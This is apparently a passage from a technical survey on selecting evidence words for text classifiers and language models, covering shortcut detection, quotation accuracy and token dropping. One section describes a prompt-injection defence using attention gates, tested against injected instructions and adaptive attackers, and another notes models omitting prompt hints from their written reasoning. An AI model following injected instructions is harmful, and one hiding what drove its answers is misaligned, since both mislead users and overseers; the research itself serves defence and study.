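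The random highlights never included the planted marks, so steering attention away from those marks can't explain the difference. Pointing to the right words evidently helped. BERT's improvement was limited, though. With 75% of the training reviews altered, human highlights raised its F1 on ordinary reviews from 0.55 to 0.83, so it had learned more about the language of praise and complaint. But it still got almost every review with swapped marks wrong, so it almost always followed the punctuation when the punctuation and the wording conflicted. A larger weight $\lambda$ made the models less sensitive to the marks.

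### Why good highlights can fail

People rarely highlight all the evidence. In the beer review from the start, an annotator might mark the colour phrase and skip the remark about carbonation. The added loss treats that remark as irrelevant, although it also concerns appearance. Annotators also disagree, so the same kind of phrase may count as evidence in one text but not in another.

Highlights may also leave out words that a model needs. A person knows what "ruby" means when describing a beer, but a classifier may need other words to interpret it. In the pathology study described earlier, classifiers trained only on marked passages did worst. Bao and colleagues addressed this mismatch in *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018). On tasks with plenty of labelled data, they trained a model to translate human highlights into the attention that a well-trained classifier develops.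 On tasks with few labelled examples, they then used the translated attention as the target instead of the highlights themselves.

Finally, a model can learn to match the highlights without relying on the highlighted words for its predictions. Herrewijnen and colleagues trained the attention of BERT's last layer, where each token's vector already contains information from the rest of the text, so high attention to "ruby" may still pass on information about "delicious". They compared attention with SHAP, an attribution technique that estimates each word's contribution by comparing predictions with different words removed. On SST, training with Kullback–Leibler divergence raised the chance that a highlighted token received more attention than an unhighlighted one from 49% to 83%. When tokens were ranked by SHAP score instead, the chance fell from 64% to 61%.

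SHAP showed no difference even in the punctuation experiment, where highlights had clearly changed the predictions, so it may fail to detect subtle changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues report that Ferreira, Titov and Aziz reached a similar result with other attribution techniques in 2025. High agreement between attention and highlights is therefore poor evidence that a classifier uses the highlighted words.

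### Training the extractor and classifier together

Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023), in *REFER*, try to ensure that the selected words match the highlights and also affect the prediction. An extractor scores every token and keeps the top $k$ per cent. A separate classifier then receives the full text $x$, the selected words $r$ and the text without them, $x \setminus r$. Besides ordinary cross-entropy and a penalty for departing from human highlights, training minimises two terms based on the differences

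$$\mathrm{CE}(r) - \mathrm{CE}(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{CE}(x) - \mathrm{CE}(x \setminus r),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy for the correct label. These are versions of sufficiency and, with its sign reversed, comprehensiveness. A margin sets a limit beyond which widening the gap earns no further reward.

Because this selection is all-or-nothing, REFER estimates the gradient used for training. It adds noise to the scores and compares the selection before and after shifting the scores slightly in the direction that would lower the loss. This lets the extractor learn from the classifier's errors as well as from the highlights.

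The next table shows what each part of the training contributed. The scores run from 0 to 1, and the faithfulness score combines sufficiency and comprehensiveness. UNIREX is an earlier method with similar aims.

| Training | Faithfulness | Agreement with highlights | Combined score, including task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNIREX, both aims | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| REFER, highlights only | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
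| REFER, faithfulness only | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| REFER, both aims | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Training REFER on highlights as well as its faithfulness terms nearly tripled its agreement with people and slightly lowered its faithfulness. It is encouraging that the two aims conflict so little, but REFER trains directly on the quantities behind its faithfulness score, and Hsia and colleagues showed that such scores can rise substantially without better rationales. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini also report better accuracy on out-of-distribution data. They did not compare against random highlights, so the gain could come from the extra training terms, as in Herrewijnen and colleagues' experiments.

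### MASKER: learning not to depend on keywords

A program can list the words a classifier should rely on less, so nobody has to highlight text by hand. Moon, Mo and colleagues (2020) observe in *MASKER* that fine-tuned classifiers often rely on a few keywords. For example, a classifier for the topic Apple may accept "I ate an apple this morning" and miss a sentence about Tim Cook that doesn't name the company.

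To choose the keywords, they train an ordinary classifier and then add up the attention each word receives over the whole training set. For a task with two labels, they keep the 20 highest-scoring words. A version that needs less computation selects words that are unusually frequent in one class, but on product reviews it selected uninformative ones such as "305".

Suppose a collection of film reviews often mentions a director named Varga, mostly with praise, and "Varga" becomes a keyword. MASKER then trains a new classifier with two additional tasks. In one, it masks each keyword with a probability of 50% and trains the model to fill in the missing word. Given "___'s slow, rain-soaked thrillers", the model has to work out "Varga" from the description. This is BERT's pretraining task applied to keywords. Simply training the classifier on texts with masked keywords worked less well.

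The other task masks each of the remaining words with a probability of 90%. A review might shrink to "Varga" and two or three stray words, and training then pushes the prediction towards equal probabilities for all labels. The loss for this is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,f(\hat{x})\big),$$

where $U$ gives every label the same probability and $\hat{x}$ is the masked review. A classifier that depends on the name alone would still be confident. If it gives "positive" a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.51, compared with 0.02 for a probability of 0.6. Being unsure is the right response here, since most of the review is missing.

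Moon and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers on IMDB, SST and reviews of fine food, and tested each one on the other two datasets. The table shows BERT's accuracy for four of the six train-test pairs, averaged over five runs.

| Keywords and additional tasks | IMDB → SST | SST → food | Food → SST | Food → IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 85.9 | 87.6 | 67.6 | 77.3 |
| Random keywords, filling in only | 87.3 | 78.0 | 78.8 | 84.6 |
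| Random keywords, uncertainty only | 86.8 | 85.9 | 79.5 | 84.6 |
| Attention keywords, filling in only | 87.5 | 90.1 | 75.6 | 79.3 |
| Attention keywords, uncertainty only | 87.7 | 87.2 | 75.8 | 82.1 |
| Attention keywords, both tasks | 88.0 | 89.2 | 80.0 | 85.6 |

The full method improved on ordinary BERT in all six pairs and kept its accuracy on the training domains. The gains were largest for models trained on food reviews. For those models, however, random keywords did nearly as well as the full method and better than chosen keywords with only one additional task, much like the result with random highlights. The choice of keywords mattered more for models trained on SST, where filling in random keywords lowered accuracy on food reviews by almost 10 points.

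Moon and colleagues didn't report results for random keywords with both tasks together, which would be the fairest comparison. They trained the MASKER models for about twice as many passes through the data as ordinary BERT, although they trained every model until it stopped improving. The uncertainty loss had a weight of only 0.0001 in these experiments, so a 90% prediction from the name alone would add 0.00005 to the total loss.

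Choosing keywords by attention helped more consistently with recognising texts that belong to none of the known classes. On Amazon reviews, the full method scored 85.5 on a measure where random guessing scores 50, compared with 78.5 for ordinary BERT and 81.5 for the better of the two versions with random keywords.

### UNMASK: testing whether a classifier uses a shortcut

MASKER treats a keyword as a possible shortcut because it receives a lot of attention, but good evidence does too. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, look for shortcuts more selectively. They show the language model GPT-4o small batches of training texts without their labels and ask for superficial patterns that aren't needed for the task. Each suggestion comes with a line of code that tests whether a text has the pattern. In the director example, the code would check whether the text contains "Varga". A second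 language model checks the code, and the program removes duplicates.

Statistics then show which patterns go with a label. Suppose the name occurs in 200 of 1,000 positive reviews and 50 of 1,000 negative ones. The odds ratio is

$$\frac{200/800}{50/950} = 4.75,$$

well above the minimum of 1.5. A pattern must also pass a significance test corrected for the large number of patterns, then pass again on texts set aside for this purpose. For MNLI, this process cut 625 suggestions to 10.

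A pattern can predict the label without the classifier using it. UNMASK first checks whether the classifier assigns the associated label too often to texts that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. GPT-4o then rewrites texts to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label, for example changing "Varga's direction is superb" to "The direction is superb". If the probability of "positive" falls from 0.93 to 0.80, the name contributed 13 percentage points. UNMASK counts a pattern as a shortcut the classifier uses if the average fall is above 3 points and statistically significant. In a human check of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 had kept the correct label.

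On MNLI, 9 of the 10 patterns passed for BERT and 6 for RoBERTa. These are four of them, with the average change in the associated label's probability after removal.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Change (points) | In use by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Follows | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both models |
| The second sentence has a negation | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both models |
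| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradicts | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT only |
| "Always" or "every", then "never" or "no" | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

The classifiers may use the pattern in the last row, since the average change was well above 3 points. Ravuru and Srivastava take that row as a sign that classifiers don't necessarily use a strongly correlated pattern, but the test had only 27 distinct texts for it and, by their own estimate, about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the observed size.

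The same lines of code can then group the training texts by label and by whether they contain each pattern. In the director example, keeping 50 reviews from each of the four groups would make the name equally common under both labels. One debiasing method retrains only the classifier's final layer on balanced groups like these. Others give less weight to examples whose labels can be predicted from the patterns alone.

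The best method depended on the task. On HANS, a test built so that shared words are misleading, reweighting raised BERT's accuracy from about 52% to 65%, while retraining the final layer didn't help. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or not, retraining the final layer worked best. It raised BERT's accuracy on its worst combination of label and demographic group from 59.0% to 71.8%, but lowered its average accuracy from 92.6% to 91.0%. An earlier study reached 70.1% for the worst group using human-labelled groups. UNMASK found patterns covering six of the eight demographic groups by itself, but missed "male" and "female".

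### When a distrusted word is real evidence

The director's name is a shortcut if the reviewer's opinion lies elsewhere in the text. But in "as gripping as anything Varga has made", the name is part of the opinion, and a classifier that ignored it would lose some of the meaning. The name can also help when the rest of a review is unclear. In the example, 80% of the reviews that mention Varga are positive, so predicting "positive" from the name would be right 80% of the time. Balancing the groups removes that advantage on similar reviews but protects the classifier if Varga's next film is a failure.

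MASKER only mildly limits the use of keywords in such cases. It discourages a confident prediction from "Varga" when most of the review is missing, but the classifier can still use the name when it reads the whole sentence. Moon and colleagues compared MASKER with a method that trains a classifier to correct the errors of a keyword-based one. That method lowered BERT's accuracy on food reviews from 96.5% to 94.8%, while MASKER left it unchanged. However, because its effect is mild, MASKER may leave a shortcut partly in place. It also does not distinguish "Varga" from "superb", so if both are keywords, training discourages confident predictions from either one alone.

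UNMASK is meant to make that distinction but sometimes fails. On CivilComments it flagged words such as "idiot" and "stupid", though insults are surely part of what makes a comment toxic. Removing these words lowered the probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points, more than any other pattern. For all eight demographic groups, BERT with the method that downweights predictable examples was more accurate on harmless comments and less accurate on toxic ones than with a simpler list of suspect words. A moderator using this model would wrongly remove fewer harmless comments but miss more abuse.

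On movie reviews, the check worked better. The statistics picked out sentiment words such as "superb" and "terrible", but none of the eight patterns tested on IMDB passed the removal test. Removing them barely changed the classifier's predictions, presumably because other words carried the sentiment, which the rewrites had to preserve. Ravuru and Srivastava then tried debiasing on these patterns anyway. Retraining the final layer lowered accuracy only from 92.07% to 91.85%, but erasing the patterns from the classifier's internal vectors lowered it to 72.22%. How much harm a mistaken entry on the list does therefore depends on how the classifier uses the list.

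The two methods also differ in what they require:

| | MASKER | UNMASK |
|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Training an ordinary classifier first, then a longer second training | $9.54 in language-model fees for one run on MNLI, plus debiasing |
| Needed in advance | Labels and the number of keywords | Labels, a description of the task, and a language model able to suggest patterns and rewrite texts |
| What it can distrust | Single words | Any pattern that a line of code can test, including length and word overlap |
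| What a person can check | A list of frequently attended words | Named patterns with their measured effects |

Neither MASKER nor UNMASK requires a list of known shortcuts, but both could miss a rare one. Eshuijs and colleagues planted names in 0.3% of reviews. MASKER adds up attention over the whole training set, so a name that rare would probably not reach its top 20. It would appear in about 15 of the 5,000 texts that UNMASK samples, and most batches of 40 would not contain it. Ravuru and Srivastava also point out that shortcuts involving topic or style may be impossible to express as a line of code. Someone who already suspects the director's name could skip the search and just run the removal test.

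## What role does word selection have with large language models?

Many people now classify text by prompting a large language model instead of training a classifier. They describe the labels, perhaps add a few labelled examples, and paste in the text. They can also ask for the passages that support the answer. The reply then contains a label and some words from the text, like the output of a select-then-predict model. However, the language model processes the whole text, so words outside the quoted passages may also have affected the label.

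### A quotation beside the label

A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token can depend on everything before it. If the prompt requires the label first, the probability of a label $y$ and a quotation $q$ for a text $X$ is

$$p(y \mid X)\; p(q \mid X, y).$$

If the quotation comes first, it is

$$p(q \mid X)\; p(y \mid X, q).$$

If the model writes the label before the quotation, the quotation can't have influenced the label. If it writes the quotation first, the quotation can influence the label, but the label still depends on $X$. For example, if the model quotes only the phrase about the beer's colour, "delicious" is still in the prompt and can affect the rating.

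Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, accept that such quotations are "intrinsically unfaithful", but tested whether they are accurate and whether a poor quotation is a sign of a wrong label. They gave 300 texts from each of five datasets with human highlights to GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Besides MultiRC, the datasets cover scientific claims (SciFact), personal attacks in Wikipedia comments (WikiAttack), comparisons of medical treatments (Evidence Inference) and health claims (HealthFC). Each table cell shows the figure for GPT-4, then Gemini.

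| Dataset | Replies without any valid quotation | Accuracy without quoting | Accuracy when quoting first |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 2.0% / 2.3% | 89.3% / 89.2% | 86.1% / 87.4% |
| SciFact | 0.3% / 0.0% | 84.3% / 82.0% | 83.3% / 84.1% |
| WikiAttack | 0.0% / 4.3% | 77.7% / 70.3% | 74.3% / 69.0% |
| Evidence Inference | 40.3% / 25.0% | 80.9% / 76.7% | 88.8% / 83.1% |
| HealthFC | 15.3% / 0.3% | 73.3% / 78.7% | 78.3% / 81.9% |

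Both models usually quoted correctly, except on the long articles in Evidence Inference. For that dataset and HealthFC, the researchers used GPT-4 Turbo, which they consider weaker than the original GPT-4.

Quoting made little difference to accuracy on the first three datasets and seemed to help on the other two. But the accuracy figures for quoting appear to leave out replies without a valid quotation. For GPT-4 on Evidence Inference, the reported right and wrong predictions add up to only 179 of the 300 texts. If the missing texts were harder than average, leaving them out would raise accuracy even if quoting had no effect. Gemini's gain of 3.2 points on HealthFC is more convincing, because only one text is missing.

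GPT-4 was also 4 to 5 points more accurate on four of the five datasets when it gave the label before the quotation, an order in which the quotation could not have influenced the label.

When GPT-4 chose the wrong label, its quotations often matched human highlights poorly. On SciFact, the overlap had an F1 of 0.76 when the label was right and 0.11 when it was wrong. On WikiAttack, the figures were 0.85 and 0.15. The WikiAttack gap is partly due to how the data were made. Annotators highlighted only comments they considered attacks, so if the model mistakes a harmless comment for an attack and quotes from it, the overlap is zero by definition. On HealthFC, F1 was 0.37 for right labels and 0.29 for wrong ones, so checking the quotations would give a person little warning that a label was wrong.

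### Exact quotations in 2026

In *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence*, Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on contracts. A model had to decide whether each contract supports, contradicts or doesn't mention each of 17 fixed statements, and quote the evidence. The quotation columns below cover the 1,188 cases where people had marked supporting or contradicting passages.

| Model | Accuracy | Cases with every quotation exact | F1 against human highlights |
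|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 80.8% | 48.7% | 0.493 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.6% | 77.5% | 0.625 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.1% | 70.9% | 0.594 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 74.7% | 59.7% | 0.493 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, fine-tuned on labels only | 89.6% | 72.9% | 0.564 |

GPT-5.2 had the highest accuracy of the four models without fine-tuning but the fewest exact quotations. This doesn't mean that models have become worse at quoting since GPT-4, because Elbakian and Carton accepted a reply if it had at least one valid quotation, while this test requires every quotation to match the contract exactly. Most of the inexact quotations were probably close. For each Qwen version, only three or four quotations had no approximate match in the contract.

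The last row shows that fine-tuning on labels alone also improved the quotations. Nayakanti and colleagues think this happened because the model got more labels right and therefore offered evidence more often (it gives none when it answers "not mentioned"). However, it gave quotations less often in these cases after fine-tuning, 93.4% of the time compared with 96.5% before. The quotations themselves must have improved, since every quotation was exact in 78.0% of the replies that included any, up from 61.8%.

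Even so, the model's accuracy doesn't seem to depend on quoting. When prompted for only a label, the fine-tuned version reached 89.9% and the original Qwen model reached 75.3%, both slightly higher than with quotations.

Software can make a language model quote its sources exactly. In *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Signé (2026) restricts the model when quoting to tokens that continue a passage in the source document. Earlier methods that mix quotations with generated text fell below 40% exact extraction in technical domains. "Faithful" in this title means that the quotation matches the source, but the model may have based its answer on a different passage.

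### Explanations in the model's own words

A model can also explain its answer in its own sentences, which can include background knowledge that isn't in the text. For the beer review, it might add that a clear ruby colour is desirable in a red ale. Such an explanation is harder to test than a highlighted phrase. One can delete the phrase and rerun the classifier, but a general remark about red ales has no corresponding words in the review to delete.

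A language model's written explanation can also omit information that influenced its answer. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which models used hints in the prompt but didn't mention them in their written reasoning. This also happens in recent models trained to reason before answering. Puli and colleagues' Llama 3 experiment showed that lists of selected words can leave out such information too.

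In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) tested whether learning to explain makes a model less dependent on shortcuts. They trained six models of 140 to 774 million parameters to give a label followed by an explanation, and compared them with models trained to give only a label. One test used examples in which common word patterns point to the wrong label. For instance, "sleeping" usually goes with the label "contradiction" in their natural language inference data, so the test included sentences with that word and a different label.

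The effect depended on the amount of training data. With 1,000 examples, explanations raised the larger BART model's accuracy on these hard cases from 73.8% to 75.9%. With 10,000 examples, they lowered the smaller BART model's accuracy from 71.1% to 66.6%. Larger models generally benefited more than smaller ones from the same family. The content of the explanations also mattered. When Ross and colleagues paired each example with another example's explanation, the larger BART model scored 2.5 points lower than when it was trained without explanations. In Herrewijnen and colleagues' experiments, however, random highlights often helped about as much as human ones.

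In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) tested how well models that explain their predictions perform on 19 out-of-distribution datasets covering inference, fact-checking and errors in machine-written summaries. They fine-tuned T5-Large and OLMo-7B on one of two datasets with explanations. The highest average label F1 across the 19 datasets, 63.2, came from an OLMo model trained on only 128 examples per label, so a small number of explained examples can be enough. The choice of training dataset mattered more than the method of choosing examples from it.

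Models that predicted labels more accurately also tended to give explanations that scored higher on an automatic measure of acceptability. That measure correlated moderately with human ratings (0.48), but the raters judged only whether an explanation justified the correct label, which is a test of plausibility rather than faithfulness. All the models in the main comparisons give explanations, so these comparisons don't show whether explaining improved accuracy on new data.

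### Dropping tokens to save time

Selection inside current language models is often meant to reduce computation. A long document takes a lot of computation because every layer processes every token. *TokenGate* (Patel, Ranjan et al., 2026) adds a small network to an early layer that scores each token and passes only the $K$ highest-scoring tokens to later layers.

A hard cut-off gives no gradient for learning the scores, so the scores also affect attention among the tokens that remain. In a simplified form, the attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$ is

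$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{g_j \exp(z_{ij})}{\sum_k g_k \exp(z_{ik})},$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the ordinary attention score and $g_j$ the gate computed from token $j$'s importance. If more attention to a token would lower the loss, training raises its importance. Each training step averages the loss with all tokens kept and the loss with a randomly chosen smaller $K$, so the same model can work with different budgets.

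With Qwen3-1.7B, the method produced the first word of an answer 1.4 to 11.3 times faster, depending on the task, and used 1.5 to 3.4 times less memory. It was at least as accurate as a fine-tuned model that processed every token in every layer. In one example, it kept 256 of about 5,000 tokens and still correctly named a film director's birthplace. Patel and colleagues tested question answering, summarisation, code completion and information extraction, but they didn't test misleading text or a change of domain, so their results don't show that selection makes a model more robust.

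The kept tokens aren't a rationale in the select-then-predict sense. In the main experiments, the model drops tokens after attention has run twice, so the kept tokens can contain information from the dropped ones. YOFO had the same problem, though it dropped tokens much later.

For summaries, the model sometimes kept minor words at the ends of phrases. This makes sense in a model where each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, because the last word of a phrase can collect information from the others. This explanation also fits a test in which the researchers dropped tokens at random and the model trained with TokenGate remained more accurate than an ordinary fine-tuned model. They suggest that training had spread information among the tokens. Giving only the kept words to a fresh model, as Jiang and colleagues did with YOFO, could test how much information those words contain.

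### Attention gates for text from untrusted sources

*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses gates of the same mathematical form to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that a language model will process. Software outside the model marks each token as trusted, such as the user's request, or untrusted, such as a downloaded page. Training sets how strongly each attention head responds to each kind of token. All untrusted tokens share the same gate in a given head, so the method selects tokens by their source rather than their relevance.

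These gates act on attention weights, so layer normalisation doesn't cancel them as it can cancel a gate on a word's embedding. They reduce the attention an untrusted token receives but don't delete the token. Suppose a head gives one trusted and one untrusted token the same score. With gates of 1 and 0.1, the untrusted token receives $0.1/1.1$, or 9%, of the attention. If there are 100 such untrusted tokens, together they receive $10/11$, or 91%.

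The researchers tested the gates on AgentDojo, where a model uses tools to complete tasks and encounters injected instructions meant to divert it. They compared learned gates for GPT-OSS-20B with applying the same reduction to untrusted text in every attention head.

| Gates | User tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Learned for each head | 59.6% | 1.1% |
| Same reduction in every head | 60.8% | 11.1% |
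| Stronger reduction in every head | 50.8% | 1.5% |

Learning separate gates helped. Most heads learned to pay less attention to untrusted text, but a minority learned to pay more. In a separate email test, the model flagged 28.2% of injected instructions with only this minority's gates active, 11.0% without gates, and 3.1% with all the gates active. It rarely followed the instructions in any version.

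The defence also worked against stronger attacks, but not completely. Attackers trained to rewrite the injected instructions succeeded up to 97% of the time against ordinary GPT-OSS-20B and up to 10% of the time against the model with gates. When attackers had full access to the model, the gates roughly tripled the computation needed to reach a 50% success rate.

Shilov and colleagues trained another defence, SecAlign, on the same data, which contained only single requests. SecAlign changes many more of the model's parameters than the gates do. When test prompts included five worked examples, Llama 3.3 70B scored 56.3% on a set of difficult exam questions without a defence, 54.8% with the gates and 16.1% with SecAlign. With SecAlign, it often answered one of the worked examples instead of the final question. The researchers conclude that limiting what training can change makes a model less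 likely to learn such a shortcut.

The benefit may not carry over from these agent tasks to text classification. The whole review may come from an untrusted source, yet the model has to use it. Every word in the review would then have the same gate within a head, so the gate wouldn't change the weight of "delicious" relative to "ruby". The gates might stop an instruction in the review from making the model answer "positive", but they can't separate evidence about appearance from evidence about taste.

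### Which model does a TEFM rationale describe?

In *TEFM*, Hou, Sha and colleagues (2026) select features of structured records instead of words. One of their tasks is to predict whether a patient died in hospital. A full record takes almost 4,000 tokens, so an encoder compresses it into about 35. They fine-tune a language model on the compressed records, then train a separate extractor to find a small set of features that supports the prediction.

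Running the language model for every possible selection would be slow, and the discrete codes block the gradient. The researchers therefore train a small network $h$ to imitate the language model's predictions from the encoder's output $E(x)$. For a record $x$ and a mask $z$ of values between 0 and 1, the extractor minimises

$$\|E(x \odot z) - E(x)\|^2 + \mathrm{KL}\big(h(E(x))\,\|\,h(E(x \odot z))\big) + 0.1\sum_i z_i.$$

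The first term preserves the encoder's representation of the record, the second preserves the small network's prediction, and the third favours fewer features. The mask is therefore trained to be faithful to the encoder and the small network. It is faithful to the language model only as far as the small network imitates that model accurately on both masked and complete records.

The evaluation involves the language model more directly. Hou and colleagues keep only the highest-scoring features, encode the reduced record again and measure accuracy on the resulting codes.

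| Features kept | TEFM | SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74.7% | 70.5% | 54.9% |
| 10% | 77.0% | 74.3% | 60.4% |
| 20% | 80.4% | 80.4% | 65.0% |
| All | 82.1% | 82.1% | 82.1% |

TEFM's selections retain much of the useful information, and its advantage over SHAP is greatest when few features remain. But these results seem to measure accuracy against the true outcomes, not agreement with the model's predictions from complete records. If the language model wrongly predicts survival from the full record and correctly predicts death from 5% of it, the rationale counts as a success even though it reversed the prediction it was supposed to explain. The researchers also support some rationales with medical literature on severe illness, which makes them plausible but doesn't show that the model relied on them.

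Masking can change what a record means. The method turns categories and ranges of values into numbers, then multiplies them by the mask. If age group 8 has a mask value of 0.5, the encoder receives a 4, which may stand for a younger group. A mask value of 0 produces a zero, which may also be a valid value, such as "no" for a diagnosis.

### Sending only the selected text

Unselected text can still affect the answer when a model quotes its evidence, drops tokens after attention has mixed their information, or reduces attention to unselected words. To guarantee that the model receives none of the unselected text when it answers, a developer can call it twice. The first call receives the whole text and returns quotations. A program then checks that the quotations are exact, since the model could otherwise add its own conclusions to them. The second call receives only the quotations and the question.

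Elbakian and Carton tested something close to the second call by giving the models only the passages that people had highlighted. They also tested the models on the text with those passages removed. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy.

| Dataset | Whole text | Highlighted evidence only | Text without that evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 89.3% | 82.7% | 66.3% |
| SciFact | 84.3% | 90.7% | 63.3% |
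| WikiAttack | 77.7% | 91.7% | 53.3% |
| Evidence Inference | 80.9% | 92.0% | 72.1% |
| HealthFC | 73.3% | 85.0% | 67.7% |

Accuracy rose on four of the five datasets when GPT-4 received only the evidence, and Gemini's results followed the same pattern. A good selection can therefore help even a large language model. But people chose this evidence to support the correct label, so some of the gain may come from label leakage. This is most likely on WikiAttack, where harmless comments have no highlights, so an empty text in the second call is enough to suggest that the comment is harmless.

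A model's own quotations would probably help less, since they often differ from the human highlights. Elbakian and Carton didn't test a second call that used the model's quotations. GPT-4 still got 72.1% of Evidence Inference right without the highlighted passages (last column), so other passages often contain enough evidence for the right answer. A correct quotation therefore may not be the passage that an ordinary single call relied on.

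Two calls also don't reveal why the first call chose its quotations, so the dominant selector that Jacovi and Goldberg describe remains possible.
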